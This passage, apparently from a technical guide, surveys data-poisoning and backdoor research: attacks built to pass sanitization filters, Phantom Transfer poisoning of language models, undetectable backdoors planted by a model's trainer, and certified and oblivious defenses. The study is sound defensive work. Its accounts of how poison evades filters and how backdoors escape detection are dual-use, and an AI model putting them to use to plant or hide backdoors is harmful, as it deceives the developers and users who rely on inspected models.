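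Several of the guide's checks apply to poisoning too. An attack's success should rise with its budget, and a large enough budget should make it succeed every time. Otherwise, the tester's attack probably has a bug or poor settings. The tester should try several attacks and count a target as lost if any of them works. Suppose one attack changes the verdict on 50 of 100 apps and another changes it on the other 50. Each has a success rate of 50 percent, but an attacker who can choose between them succeeds on every app. An attack counts against a defense only if it stays within the defense's stated threat model. Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defense could still pass every check on their list.

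### Writing the filter into the attack

Suppose a company gives every submitted example a suspicion score $s(x,y)$ and removes those that score $\tau$ or more. An attacker who knows this can add the filter's test to the poisoning problem as a constraint:

$$\max_{D_p}\; L(V,\theta^{*})\quad\text{subject to}\quad |D_p|\le\varepsilon n,\quad s(x,y)<\tau\ \text{ for every }(x,y)\in D_p$$

As before, $\theta^{*}$ stands for the parameters that training produces from the clean data and the poison together. Any poison that satisfies the constraint gets through the filter, but the constraint leaves the attacker fewer examples to choose from, so each one usually does less damage. Companies often compute the scores from the submitted data, and then the poison can change the scores too.

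In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang attacked five common filters this way. The table shows how their two most effective attacks get past each filter.

| Filter | What it removes | How the poison gets through |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | Examples far from the average of their class | The attacker limits this distance |
| Slab | Examples far from that average along the line joining the two class averages | The attacker limits this distance too |
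| Loss | Examples that a model trained on all the data fits badly | The attacker picks poison that the poisoned model will fit well |
| SVD | Examples that depart from the main patterns in the data | A cluster of poison can become one of those patterns |
| Nearest neighbors | Examples far from their fifth-nearest neighbor | Poisoned examples are each other's neighbors |

A poisoned example that is far from all the other data can still have close neighbors if the attacker puts a dozen in almost the same place. Koh and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the filter, clustering doesn't weaken an attack on the linear classifiers they study. If a set of poisoned examples can produce a given model, copies of just two examples, one from each class, can produce it too. The attacker can add a little random noise to the copies so that the company can't catch them by deleting duplicates.

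To get poison past the loss filter, the attacker looks for a decoy, a model that makes many mistakes on the test set but still fits the clean training data fairly well. The attacker then computes poison that the decoy fits well and that leads training toward the decoy. If this works, the trained model also fits the poison well, so the filter keeps the poison.

In the experiments, the attacker added poison equal to 3 percent of the clean data, and the company removed the most suspicious 5 percent of each class. For a spam detector trained on 4,137 emails, about 124 poisoned emails raised the error rate from 3 to 24 percent. For a classifier of film reviews trained on 25,000 examples, the error rate rose from 12 to 29 percent. Koh and colleagues designed each set of poison to pass all five filters, so the attacker didn't need to know which one the company had chosen. Earlier attacks, which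 ignored the filters, failed against them. When the strongest attack on the spam detector was run without the decoy, the loss filter held the error rate to 10 percent.

This attacker knew a lot besides the filters, including the clean training data, the test set and the training procedure. When the attacker didn't have the test set, the strongest attack on the spam detector produced an error rate of 19.0 percent instead of 23.7. When the company used a loss function or training method the attacker didn't expect, the attacks still worked against four of the filters, but the loss filter significantly reduced the damage.

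The attacker could also write false labels, which someone who uploads files to an antivirus platform cannot do. Koh and colleagues therefore show that these filters do not always protect linear classifiers against well-informed attackers who control labels, but they do not establish how well the filters would work against clean-label poison. They also found their attacks less effective on two image datasets and left open whether the attacks would work on neural networks, where poison designed for one random seed might fail with another.

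### A penalty for looking suspicious

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, consider an attacker who doesn't know the defense. The attacker does know the training data, the features, the model and its training objective. The models in this study predict a number, such as the interest rate on a loan, instead of a class. With no specific filter to write into a constraint, the attacker subtracts a general measure of conspicuousness, $R$, from the damage:

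$$\max_{D_p}\;\alpha\,L(V,\theta^{*})-(1-\alpha)\,R(D_p)$$

With $\alpha=1$ the attacker cares only about damage, while with $\alpha=0.1$ the attacker cares mostly about hiding. To compute $R$ for a linear model, the attacker fits a line to the clean data and measures how far those examples typically lie from it. $R$ is smallest when the poisoned examples all lie at that typical distance on the same side of the line. These look like ordinary noisy data, but together they pull the line toward them.

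The researchers tried this attack on three defenses that limit the influence of outliers: TRIM, Huber regression and SEVER. At $\alpha=0.1$, most of these defenses made the linear models less accurate than no defense. TRIM, for example, repeatedly retrains on the examples that the current model fits best. If enough poisoned examples have pulled the fitted line toward them, some clean examples end up farther from the line than the poisoned ones, and TRIM discards the clean ones.

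The attack also has drawbacks. Stealthier poison did less damage to undefended models, and the attacker may need a lot of it. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues consider poisoning more than 20 percent of the training data. They argue that this is realistic when the data comes from sensors, because an attacker who can break into one device can often break into many others of the same make.

An attacker who knew the defense could have used the same poison, so these results also count against the three defenses under Kerckhoffs's assumption. The attacker wasn't entirely ignorant, though, because Carnerero-Cano and colleagues designed $R$ knowing that leading defenses reject examples with large errors or unusually large gradients.

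They also propose a defense, BayesClean, which removes examples outside a range that widens as the model becomes less certain. It did better than most of the other defenses when poison made up more than 20 to 30 percent of the data. But their main experiments test it with the same attack, which they did not design to beat it. Poison can increase the model's estimated uncertainty, so an attacker who knew about BayesClean might try to widen the range so that more poison gets through. The results are therefore only weak evidence that BayesClean works, though they are good evidence against TRIM.

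### A backdoor defense and three adaptive attacks

In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested their defense, Trapping and Removing, against attackers who know it. The defense relies on a small network's ability to learn a simple trigger quickly while being slow to learn what ordinary objects look like. Before training, the defender attaches a small extra branch to an image classifier. Extra terms in the loss push the backdoor into the branch and the ordinary task into the main network, and the defender removes the branch after training. Against ten standard backdoor attacks whose designers knew nothing about the model, the defense usually reduced the attack success rate to around 1 percent or less.

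In the adaptive tests, the attacker had all the clean data and knew the network's architecture, but could not interfere once the victim started training. Zhu and colleagues tried three ways of tuning the triggers.

| Aim of the trigger | Success before the defense | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Make the poison slow to learn | 99.99% | 0% |
| Keep the extra branch from learning the poison | 99.84% | 0.01% |
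| Make poisoned images resemble ordinary ones inside the network | 80.84% | 1.90% |

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the attacks failed because triggers tuned during one training run don't work well in a new run that starts from different random parameters. If so, the table is weaker evidence for the defense than it looks. The figures in the middle column appear to come from the run in which the attacker tuned the triggers, so the same poison might also fail in a new run with no defense. A tester could check this by training an undefended network on the poison from scratch. The attacker could also tune the triggers over many training runs, much as attackers design poison against several surrogate models at once.

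Another of their experiments suggests a different attack. The extra branch for one network has two blocks of layers, and with that branch a backdoor called WaNet, whose trigger is a slight warping of the image, succeeded 1.33 percent of the time. With one block or three, it succeeded about 80 percent of the time. An attacker can't change the size of the branch, but could look for a trigger that is too complex for a branch of the expected size. Zhu and colleagues leave some of these more complex triggers to future work.

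Three adaptive attacks are still much better evidence than none. But the same people designed the defense and the attacks, and Carlini and colleagues warn that researchers who have worked hard on a defense can easily convince themselves that it works.

### When the defender knows the attack

Draganov and colleagues reversed the usual test by telling the defender how the attack works. Their attack, Phantom Transfer, extends subliminal learning and passes on a teacher model's preference through short answers that don't mention what the teacher prefers.

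The defender is an AI company that wants to clean this data before training on it. A "basic" defender suspects poisoning but doesn't know the method or the target. An "oracle" defender knows both.

Draganov and colleagues count 11 defenses that work on the data, though one is a control that removes 10 percent of the examples at random. Most of the others are filters that look for unusual word frequencies, have the language model GPT-5.1-mini judge the answers, or search for outliers among numerical representations of the text. Another defense has GPT-5.1-mini rewrite every answer. The oracle classifier is trained on real poisoned examples for all four targets, which no actual defender would have.

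The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the attacker's favorite after training on the data that each defense left.

| Target | Random removal | Oracle judge | Rewriting | Oracle classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% | 34% |
| Ronald Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% | 56% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% | 36% |

Each figure comes from about 50 questions, so differences of about ten points may be chance. Draganov and colleagues describe the effects of the oracle judge and rewriting as marginal, but rewriting seems to have had more than a marginal effect for Reagan. The classifier stopped the attack completely for Stalin, but no defense came close to stopping it for all four targets.

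The word-frequency and judge filters caught at most 6 percent of the poison, and the basic versions flagged clean data at a similar rate. Both filters caught every poisoned example in a standard backdoor attack. The judge probably failed here because the attacker had already used nearly the same test. To make the poison, Draganov and colleagues gave GPT-5.1-mini an explanation of the attack, had it rate each answer three times, and discarded any answer rated above zero. Koh and colleagues did much the same when they wrote the filters into their attack. Rewriting and the classifier, which played no part in making the poison, were more effective against some targets.

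The attacker supplied every example in these datasets. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean examples, they found that the attack's success depended on the share of examples that were poisoned, not their number. 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. The results therefore matter most to a company that gets a whole fine-tuning dataset from one supplier. They are weaker evidence about an attacker who can slip a few hundred examples into a large collection.

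The results also concern only defenses that act on the data. After training, the researchers questioned the models directly and had another language model judge whether something was off in the answers. The judge flagged a problem in 100 percent of tests on models with a pro-Reagan preference and 30 percent of tests on a clean model. Questioning was much less effective on a backdoored model that favored Catholicism mainly when the user mentioned Reagan.

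Phantom Transfer meets Kerckhoffs's standard in one respect, since the attack often works even when the defender knows everything about it. But somebody may come up with a twelfth defense that stops it, just as a new attack may break a defense that has survived 11.

### Who moves last

A cipher's designer has to choose a design before attackers decide how to attack it, but data poisoning can happen before the defense exists. Someone who posted poisoned text on the web in 2023 couldn't have tailored it to a filter invented in 2026.

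The order matters because whoever chooses last can respond to the other's choice. Let $\mathrm{Adv}(d,a)$ be the attacker's advantage when the company uses defense $d$ and the attacker uses poison $a$. Then

$$\max_a\,\min_d\,\mathrm{Adv}(d,a)\;\le\;\min_d\,\max_a\,\mathrm{Adv}(d,a)$$

The left side is the outcome when the company chooses last, knowing the poison, and the right side is the outcome when the attacker chooses last, knowing the defense. Suppose a company has two filters against two kinds of poison. Each filter stops one kind but lets the other through, which gives the attacker an advantage of 0.9. The attacker's advantage is then 0.9 if the attacker chooses last and zero if the company does. If the company instead picks a filter by a secret coin flip, the attacker's expected advantage is 0.45.

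Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, studied a real case in which the poisoner has to move first. People use tools called Fawkes and LowKey to make small changes to their photographs before posting them online. The changes are meant to make a company's face recognizer, if trained on those photographs, fail to identify the same people in ordinary pictures. The person who posts the photographs is therefore the attacker, even though they are trying to protect their privacy. They can no longer change a photograph once the company has copied it.

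A recognizer that took no account of the tools misidentified their users 55 to 77 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for everyone else. But anyone can run the tools, including the company. The researchers ran them on photographs of other people and trained the recognizer to treat the altered and original versions of each face alike. After that, the tools' users were no harder to recognize than anyone else. The researchers also trained a detector that found altered photographs with 99.8 percent precision and recall.

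A company that knows nothing about the tools can also do well by waiting for newer models. An updated version of Fawkes caused a 100 percent error rate in the recognizer that its designers had targeted, but it failed against two more recent ones, MagFace and a model based on OpenAI's CLIP. LowKey fooled MagFace but not the CLIP model. These failures show that poison can fail against models its designers hadn't targeted, but they are weaker evidence about future models, because MagFace came out in March 2021, a month before the updated Fawkes, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey. A separate experiment tested the effect of waiting more directly. Researchers altered images to fool several image classifiers available in 2015, and the changes had almost no effect on much later classifiers.

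Updating the tool doesn't restore the protection. The updated version of Fawkes had fooled one recognizer every time, but when half of a person's photographs were altered with the original version and half with the update, that recognizer was wrong only 6 percent of the time. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest that a tool could add secret random changes for each user, so that a company couldn't learn to undo them by running the tool itself. They call designing such a tool an open problem, and it wouldn't help against a company that waits for better recognition models.

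They also point out that the order is reversed when someone alters their appearance in front of a camera, because that person can respond to a recognizer already in use. Carlini and colleagues wrote their guide for attacks of this kind, so their flat rejection of tests with attackers who don't know the defense is easier to justify for altered inputs than for poison planted years ago.

Even so, the order of moves justifies such tests only in a narrow set of cases. Waiting works unusually well for a face-recognition company. Faces change slowly, so the company can keep using old photographs and ignore new ones until it has a defense against the latest tools. A malware detector needs recent files, and by the next retraining some of them may come from attackers who have read about the company's filter. A face-recognition company can also test its model on ordinary photographs of people it has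 already identified, whereas a company with a backdoored detector doesn't know which trigger to test.

Choosing last also doesn't guarantee success. The oracle defenders in the Phantom Transfer experiments chose last and knew everything about the attack, but they still mostly failed. Attackers can also prepare for defenses they haven't seen. Koh and colleagues got the same poison past five filters, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues needed only a general idea of what defenders look for.

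A company can therefore reasonably rely on tests against attackers who don't know the defense when it can prove that it collected its data before anyone published that defense or a very similar one. Suppose it adopts a newly invented filter in January. Tests with older attacks are some evidence of how well the filter works on the files it already has. Before it retrains on files submitted in February, it needs to know how the filter performs against someone who has read the paper describing it.

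## What can be proved about defenses and attacks

However well a tester knows a defense, someone else may find a better attack. A certified defense comes with a proof that no attacker within a stated budget can change a given prediction, or push the error above a given bound. As with a security proof in cryptography, the proof covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. It holds even if the attacker knows the algorithm, the clean data and every random choice, and has unlimited computing power. But it limits the attacker to the budget, so it is useful only if real attackers are likely to stay within that budget.

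### A bound on overall error

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, gave an early guarantee of this kind. Citing Kerckhoffs, they assume the attacker knows the defense and all $n$ clean examples, and can add $\varepsilon n$ examples of any kind. The defender discards every example outside a permitted region $\mathcal F$, such as those too far from their class average, and trains a linear classifier on the rest.

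There are far too many possible sets of poison to try them all, but the bound doesn't require this. Let $\ell(\theta;x,y)$ be the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on one example, and $\bar L(\theta)$ its average loss on the clean data. If $\hat\theta$ is the model trained on the clean data and the poison, then for any other choice of $\theta$

$$\bar L(\hat\theta)\;\le\;\bar L(\theta)+\varepsilon\max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal F}\ell(\theta;x,y)$$

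Training minimizes the total loss, so $\hat\theta$ has no greater total loss than $\theta$ does. The left side can leave out the poison's share of that total because it cannot be negative. On the right, each of the $\varepsilon n$ poisoned examples contributes at most the worst loss that the filter permits. The right side doesn't depend on which poison the attacker picked, so the researchers only have to find the $\theta$ that minimizes it. The same search produces an actual attack, which shows how far the bound might overstate the damage.

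To turn this into a bound on test error, Steinhardt and colleagues assume that the loss on clean training data is close to the loss on new data, and that the filter removes too little clean data to matter. They also need the loss to be convex, so that training can't get stuck in a false minimum, but the loss of a neural network isn't convex.

They first tested a filter that knows the true average of each class. They certified an error of at most 7 percent for telling handwritten 1s from 7s, even if the attacker added poison equal to 30 percent of the clean data. The bound for telling dogs from fish was 10 percent. No attack they tried pushed the error above 4 percent on either task. Film reviews were much easier to attack. Adding 3 percent poison raised the error from 12 to 23 percent.

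A real company doesn't know the true averages and has to estimate them from data that includes the poison. With estimated averages, 30 percent poison raised the error to 40 percent on the digits and 22 percent on dogs and fish, because the poison shifted the averages, which in turn shifted the permitted region.

Like other limits on average error, this bound is of little use to the developer of a single app. The company also needs clean data to calculate it. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend the bound for comparing defenses at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a deployed system.

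### Deep Partition Aggregation

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, certify individual predictions, with no assumptions about the data or the loss. Their method uses the same kind of vote among separately trained models as the defense by Gao and colleagues, and has three steps:

1. A hash function, which is a fixed rule for turning an example into a number, assigns each training example to one of $k$ groups.
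2. The company trains one model on each group, using no data from the others.
3. To classify a new file, all $k$ models vote and the class with the most votes wins. A fixed rule breaks ties.

An example's group must depend only on the example itself. If the company instead assigned its files to groups in turn, one extra file could move every later file to a different group. Training also has to be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort each group and fix the random seed.

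Adding or removing one training example changes one group, and so at most one model and one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, which cuts the winner's lead by two. If the winner has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, the verdict cannot change as long as the number of additions and removals is at most

$$\rho=\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2-t}{2}\right\rfloor$$

where $t$ is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. (With more than two classes, the company calculates this for each rival class and takes the smallest result.)

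Suppose 250 models vote on which family a piece of malware belongs to. One family gets 150 votes, another gets 60, and the other 40 are scattered. With 45 changes, the attacker can at best tie the two families at 105 votes each. The certificate is therefore 45 if the leading family wins ties. If it loses ties, the certificate is 44, because 44 changes still leave it ahead by 106 to 104.

These figures count additions and removals. Altering a file counts as two changes because the new version may belong to a different group, so either certificate covers only 22 altered files. If the attacker can change only labels and the hash function doesn't use labels, each change affects only one group, so the limit is again 45 or 44.

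The certificate also limits the attacker's advantage in the poisoning game. Let $b$ be the attacker's budget in additions and removals, and $\rho(x)$ the certificate for a target $x$ that the company would get from the clean sample. Whenever $\rho(x)\ge b$, the poisoned verdict is the same as the clean one, so

$$\mathrm{Adv}_A\;\le\;\Pr[\rho(x)<b]$$

A company under attack doesn't have the clean sample, but the proof also works starting from the data it received. If the company calculates a certificate of 45 from that data, and the data differs from the clean data by at most 45 additions and removals, then the clean data would have given the same verdict. The company can therefore attach a certificate to every verdict of a deployed detector. The verdict may still be wrong, since a certificate shows only that poison within the budget didn't change it.

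The same reasoning applies to a file that contains a trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this protects against backdoors as long as the trigger doesn't also fool a cleanly trained model.

### What the votes cost

Each model is trained on only a small part of the data, which lowers its accuracy. The table gives some of Levine and Feizi's original results. The median certificate is the largest number of additions and removals for which at least half the test images were both correctly classified and certified.

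| Images | Models | Median certificate | Accuracy of the vote | Average accuracy of one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 448 | 95.85% | 76.97% |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 509 | 93.36% | 49.54% |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 20 | 89.20% | 73.94% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 9 | 70.16% | 56.39% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.65% | 35.17% |

A certificate can't exceed half the number of models, so a company that wants large certificates needs many models. But with 250 models on CIFAR-10, each learns from about 200 images, and they disagree so often that the certificates shrink. Even the better version, with 50 models, gets 70 percent of images right, while the unprotected model in AprilPyone and Kiya's experiments got 95 percent. Training all 50 took only about 75 minutes on one graphics processor because the data is divided among them, but the company has to run all 50 for every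 prediction.

Much stronger guarantees are possible if the attacker can change only labels. Every model can then safely learn from all the images without their labels, so only the labels need to be divided into separate groups, one for each model. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi reached a median certificate of 392 changed labels and an accuracy of 89 percent.

Later papers improved on the same idea. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example to train several models, in a pattern chosen to increase the certificates. *Run-Off Election* (2023) adds a second round of voting, in which every model chooses between the two leading classes. In the malware example, the 40 models that voted for neither leading family would vote for one of the two in the second round.

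The *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if even the best learner needs at least $n$ clean examples to get a prediction right, no method trained on $N$ examples can tolerate more than about $N/n$ poisoned ones. If the best learner needs 1,000 images, a dataset of 50,000 could tolerate around 50 poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. If the conjecture holds, Deep Partition Aggregation is within a constant factor of the best possible defense, provided that it uses the learner that needs the fewest examples.

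### Newer certificates

The original certificate assumes that a single changed example can change a model's vote, which is often far too pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many changed labels each model can withstand, then finds the fewest changes that would overturn the ensemble's vote. Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2, ties go to the winner, and changing any model's vote takes at least 20 labels. The original method certifies the result against three changed labels. But the attacker has to change four models' votes, which takes at least 80 labels, so the result is safe against 79.

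On CIFAR-10, ten models certified in this way tolerated up to 26.5 percent more changed labels, in the median, than 1,000 models did under the original method, so a company may not need to split its data so finely. The result covers only attacks on labels, and the exact calculation applies to an idealized neural network of infinite width.

Other researchers certify a single model trained in the ordinary way, which avoids the drawbacks of voting. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) calculates limits on what poison can do during gradient-based training. These limits are always valid but may be loose, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that limits of this type can become useless after a few training steps. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) gives exact answers, so a failure to certify a prediction means a successful attack exists. Exact methods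 tend to need a lot of computation, and an earlier one for label attacks, also based on integer programming, could handle only a few hundred training examples.

Deep Partition Aggregation also treats a barely altered file the same as a completely new one. Rose and Oprea (2026) set four limits on the attacker in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*: how many training examples the attacker may alter, how far their features may move, how far their labels may change, and how much the attacker may alter the file to be classified. The company trains many models on random subsamples with random noise added, and averages their predictions. If the noise is large compared with the attacker's changes, the noisy datasets look much the same with and without the poison, so the average prediction can't change much.

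Rose and Oprea's certificate gives a stronger guarantee against backdoors than Deep Partition Aggregation does. Deep Partition Aggregation guarantees that a file with a trigger gets the verdict a cleanly trained detector would give that file with the trigger still in it. Rose and Oprea's certificate guarantees the verdict the file would have received with no trigger and no poison, if the trigger is small enough to fit the budget.

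### Certificates for language models

A language model produces text one token at a time, and each token affects all the later ones. Some changes to an answer's wording also don't matter. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore certifies two properties. An answer is stable if the attacker can't change any of it, and valid if the attacker can't turn it into an output on a list of harmful ones, such as advice to mix bleach with ammonia.

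The largest experiment split 50,000 examples of an AI agent calling software tools into 500 groups of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of a language model with about a billion parameters on each group. The 500 models then voted on which call to make. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5 percent of the data, to make the agent issue a different valid call. That is almost the maximum of 250 for 500 models. The vote picked the right tool 67 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the model without fine-tuning.

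Training and setting up all 500 models took less than two hours on one graphics processor, because the method adjusts only a small number of added parameters in each copy. Answering a request took 150 seconds when the 500 models ran one after another, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running them in parallel could remove the delay but would need far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made answers about six times faster, but lowered the median certificate to 163 and the accuracy to 54 percent.

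The certificates were much weaker for preference data, which Ghitu and Wicker split into only 20 groups. With run-off voting, they could certify an average of about eight tokens of an answer as stable if the attacker changed one example, and about one token if the attacker changed nine. They also poisoned 10 percent of the preference data with an existing attack. In the case where the attack worked best against a single model, voting reduced its success rate from 48.9 to 5.7 percent. The attack far exceeded the certified budget, but it was not adaptive.

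These certificates cover fine-tuning and preference data but not pretraining. All 500 models start from the same pretrained model, and a backdoor in that model could change every vote. To certify pretraining by the same method, a developer would have to pretrain hundreds of models, each on a fraction of the text.

### Backdoors planted by the trainer

The attacker can also be the one who trains the model. In Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that decides on loan applications. The company wants to sell applicants a tiny change, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, that will get any application approved. The bank can test the model as much as it likes before using it.

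The company wins if it can produce a model and a secret key that meet two conditions. Anyone with the key must be able to reverse the verdict on any application by changing it slightly, and no efficient test can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one. The second condition is the same indistinguishability game, with models in place of ciphertexts. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test that only submits inputs to the model can detect it, and white-box undetectable if no efficient test can detect it even when the bank has the model's complete description.

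One construction uses the signature check described earlier, which reverses the verdict on any application that contains a valid digital signature. The bank can't discover this by submitting applications, because the original and backdoored models differ only on applications with a valid signature, and finding one without the key would mean forging a signature. The construction works for any model and assumes only that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert), which is enough to build secure signatures.

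If the bank can read the model's weights, it may notice the signature check, but it still couldn't find an input that activates the backdoor. Seeing some customers' altered applications wouldn't help it make new ones either, since the signatures resist chosen-message attacks. Further training may not remove the backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues show how to convert any neural network into one that gives the same outputs but doesn't change under gradient descent.

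The other construction hides the backdoor even from someone who reads the weights. It uses a network with one hidden layer of random features:

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_{i} w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\langle g_i,x\rangle$ multiplies matching entries of the two lists of numbers and adds up the results. An honest trainer draws each $g_i$ from a normal distribution, draws $b_i$ at random as well, and uses the data only to choose the weights $w_i$. The dishonest company picks a secret vector $s$ and draws each $g_i$ so that $\langle g_i,s\rangle$ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $s$ to an application then moves every cosine by half a period:

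$$\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x+s\rangle+b_i)\big)\approx-\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)$$

Every term changes sign, so the verdict does too. The bank can see all the $g_i$, but to tell them from honest ones it would have to solve the Continuous Learning With Errors problem, which is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers use these lattice problems as the basis for encryption meant to resist quantum computers.

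| | Signature check | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| What the bank can examine | The model's outputs | Also its weights and training data |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Continuous Learning With Errors is hard |
| Models it works on | Any | One hidden layer of random cosine features |
| Can an observer copy the trigger? | No | Yes, by subtracting one original application from its altered version |

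With random features, the company runs the correct training algorithm on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers. Even a proof that it had followed the algorithm wouldn't reassure the bank, unless the bank supplied the random numbers or could check where they came from. Although a random seed can protect a defender who draws it, a dishonest trainer can also use one to hide a backdoor.

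Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction, based on the hardness of a statistical problem called sparse PCA, for networks with a different type of hidden unit. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that both white-box results cover only single-layer networks whose random weights come from a known distribution. Later constructions for arbitrary networks use indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program to hide how it works, which is still impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends white-box undetectability to deep networks. Its guarantee is statistical, so it holds however much computing power the detector has.

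### A game for catching the trigger

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to recognize an input that activates it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this in a game:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution $D$ of inputs and an original model $f$ from a given class.
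2. The challenger draws a trigger $x^*$ at random from $D$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored model $f^*$ from the same class. It must give a different answer from $f$ on $x^*$, but may differ from $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

If the attacker could choose the trigger, the defender would have no chance, because nothing would distinguish the original model from the backdoored one. With a random trigger, and unlimited computing time for the defender, the best guaranteed chance of winning is

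$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension of the class. Detection becomes reliable when $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$.

The defender's method resembles Deep Partition Aggregation. The defender draws a small random sample of inputs, labels them with the suspect model, trains a new model on them, and uses it to predict the answer for the suspicious input. The defender repeats this many times and takes a vote among the predictions. Most samples contain no input on which $f$ and $f^*$ differ, so the backdoor doesn't affect most of the new models. If the result of the vote differs from the suspect model's answer, the defender rejects the input. For $d=1{,}000$ and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, the defender provably wins at least 98.5 percent of the time, given enough repetitions.

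If the backdoor may affect one input in a thousand, the guarantee no longer holds. The attacker can pick 1,000 equally common inputs that the class can label in every possible way, label them at random, and change one label. The other 999 labels give no information about the changed one, so the defender can only guess.

The voting method can take exponential time, but Christiano and colleagues prove that a fast defense exists for any class that is fast to learn. Sometimes defense is even easier than learning. Suppose the model is a decision tree with 1,000 leaves and yes-or-no features, and all inputs are equally likely. A backdoor that affects very few inputs must involve a leaf deep in the original or the backdoored tree, but fewer than one in a million ordinary inputs reach depth 30 or beyond. The defender therefore only has to check how deep the suspicious input goes.

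If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no fast defense for the class of all reasonably small circuits, which can represent almost any practical program. The attacker can obfuscate the model so that a fast defense cannot detect its special treatment of $x^*$.

### What this means for someone who controls only data

In these results, attackers make backdoors undetectable by writing a signature check into the model, choosing its random features or obfuscating its code. Someone who uploads files to an antivirus platform cannot do any of these things, so the results do not show that poisoned data can create undetectable backdoors.

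Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors planted through data poisoning would probably fail their white-box test, because existing defenses can find statistical traces that such backdoors leave in a model. They base this judgment on particular defenses and have not proved that poisoning is always detectable. Kaneko's theorem provides firmer support, but only for secret triggers that the attacker installs through labels alone. The Phantom Transfer attack evaded nearly every filter its designers tried, but nobody has proved that it must evade them.

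Defenses do carry over to weaker attackers. The attacker in Christiano and colleagues' game may modify the model in any way, so when the defender wins, the result also covers attackers who can change the model only through its training data. But the game's other conditions must still hold. One is that the attacker uses a random input from the ordinary distribution, which isn't the case when an attacker targets one particular app or adds an unusual trigger to malware.

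### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, and compares this to washing your hands without checking for germs first. The method comes from an older technique for correcting unreliable programs.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 10, but someone has tampered with it so that it gives 9 for $7+5$ instead of 2. A user who doesn't trust it can pick a random number, say 4, and ask for $7+4$, which is 1, and $5-4$, which is also 1. The program then adds the two results and correctly gives 2, so the user gets the right answer without asking for $7+5$. Some random numbers lead back to $7+5$, so the user repeats the process with new random numbers and takes the most common answer.

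A defender can do something similar with a machine-learning model if the true labels follow a suitable pattern. To classify an input chosen by the attacker, the defender queries the model at random points that look like ordinary inputs and combines the answers. The attacker can't have corrupted the model's answers at many of those points without lowering its overall accuracy. The defender doesn't need to see the weights and assumes only what it can test about the model, such as its accuracy. The defender is guaranteed to get essentially the same answer whether or not the model had a backdoor, but that answer may be wrong for some inputs.

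Randomized smoothing, a common defense that averages the model's answers on slightly altered copies of an input, doesn't give this protection, because an attacker who knows which input matters can corrupt the whole area around it. The 2022 paper also proposed smoothing against backdoors, but this defense works only if the defender knows roughly how much the trigger changes the input.

The proofs in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* cover labels that are close to a linear function or a polynomial, and a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. The method must also use fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise the defender could train one instead. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real models. Before relying on these proofs, a company would have to show that the true labels in its task,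 such as which files are malicious, are close enough to one of these kinds of function.

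## Choosing which attackers a defense must withstand

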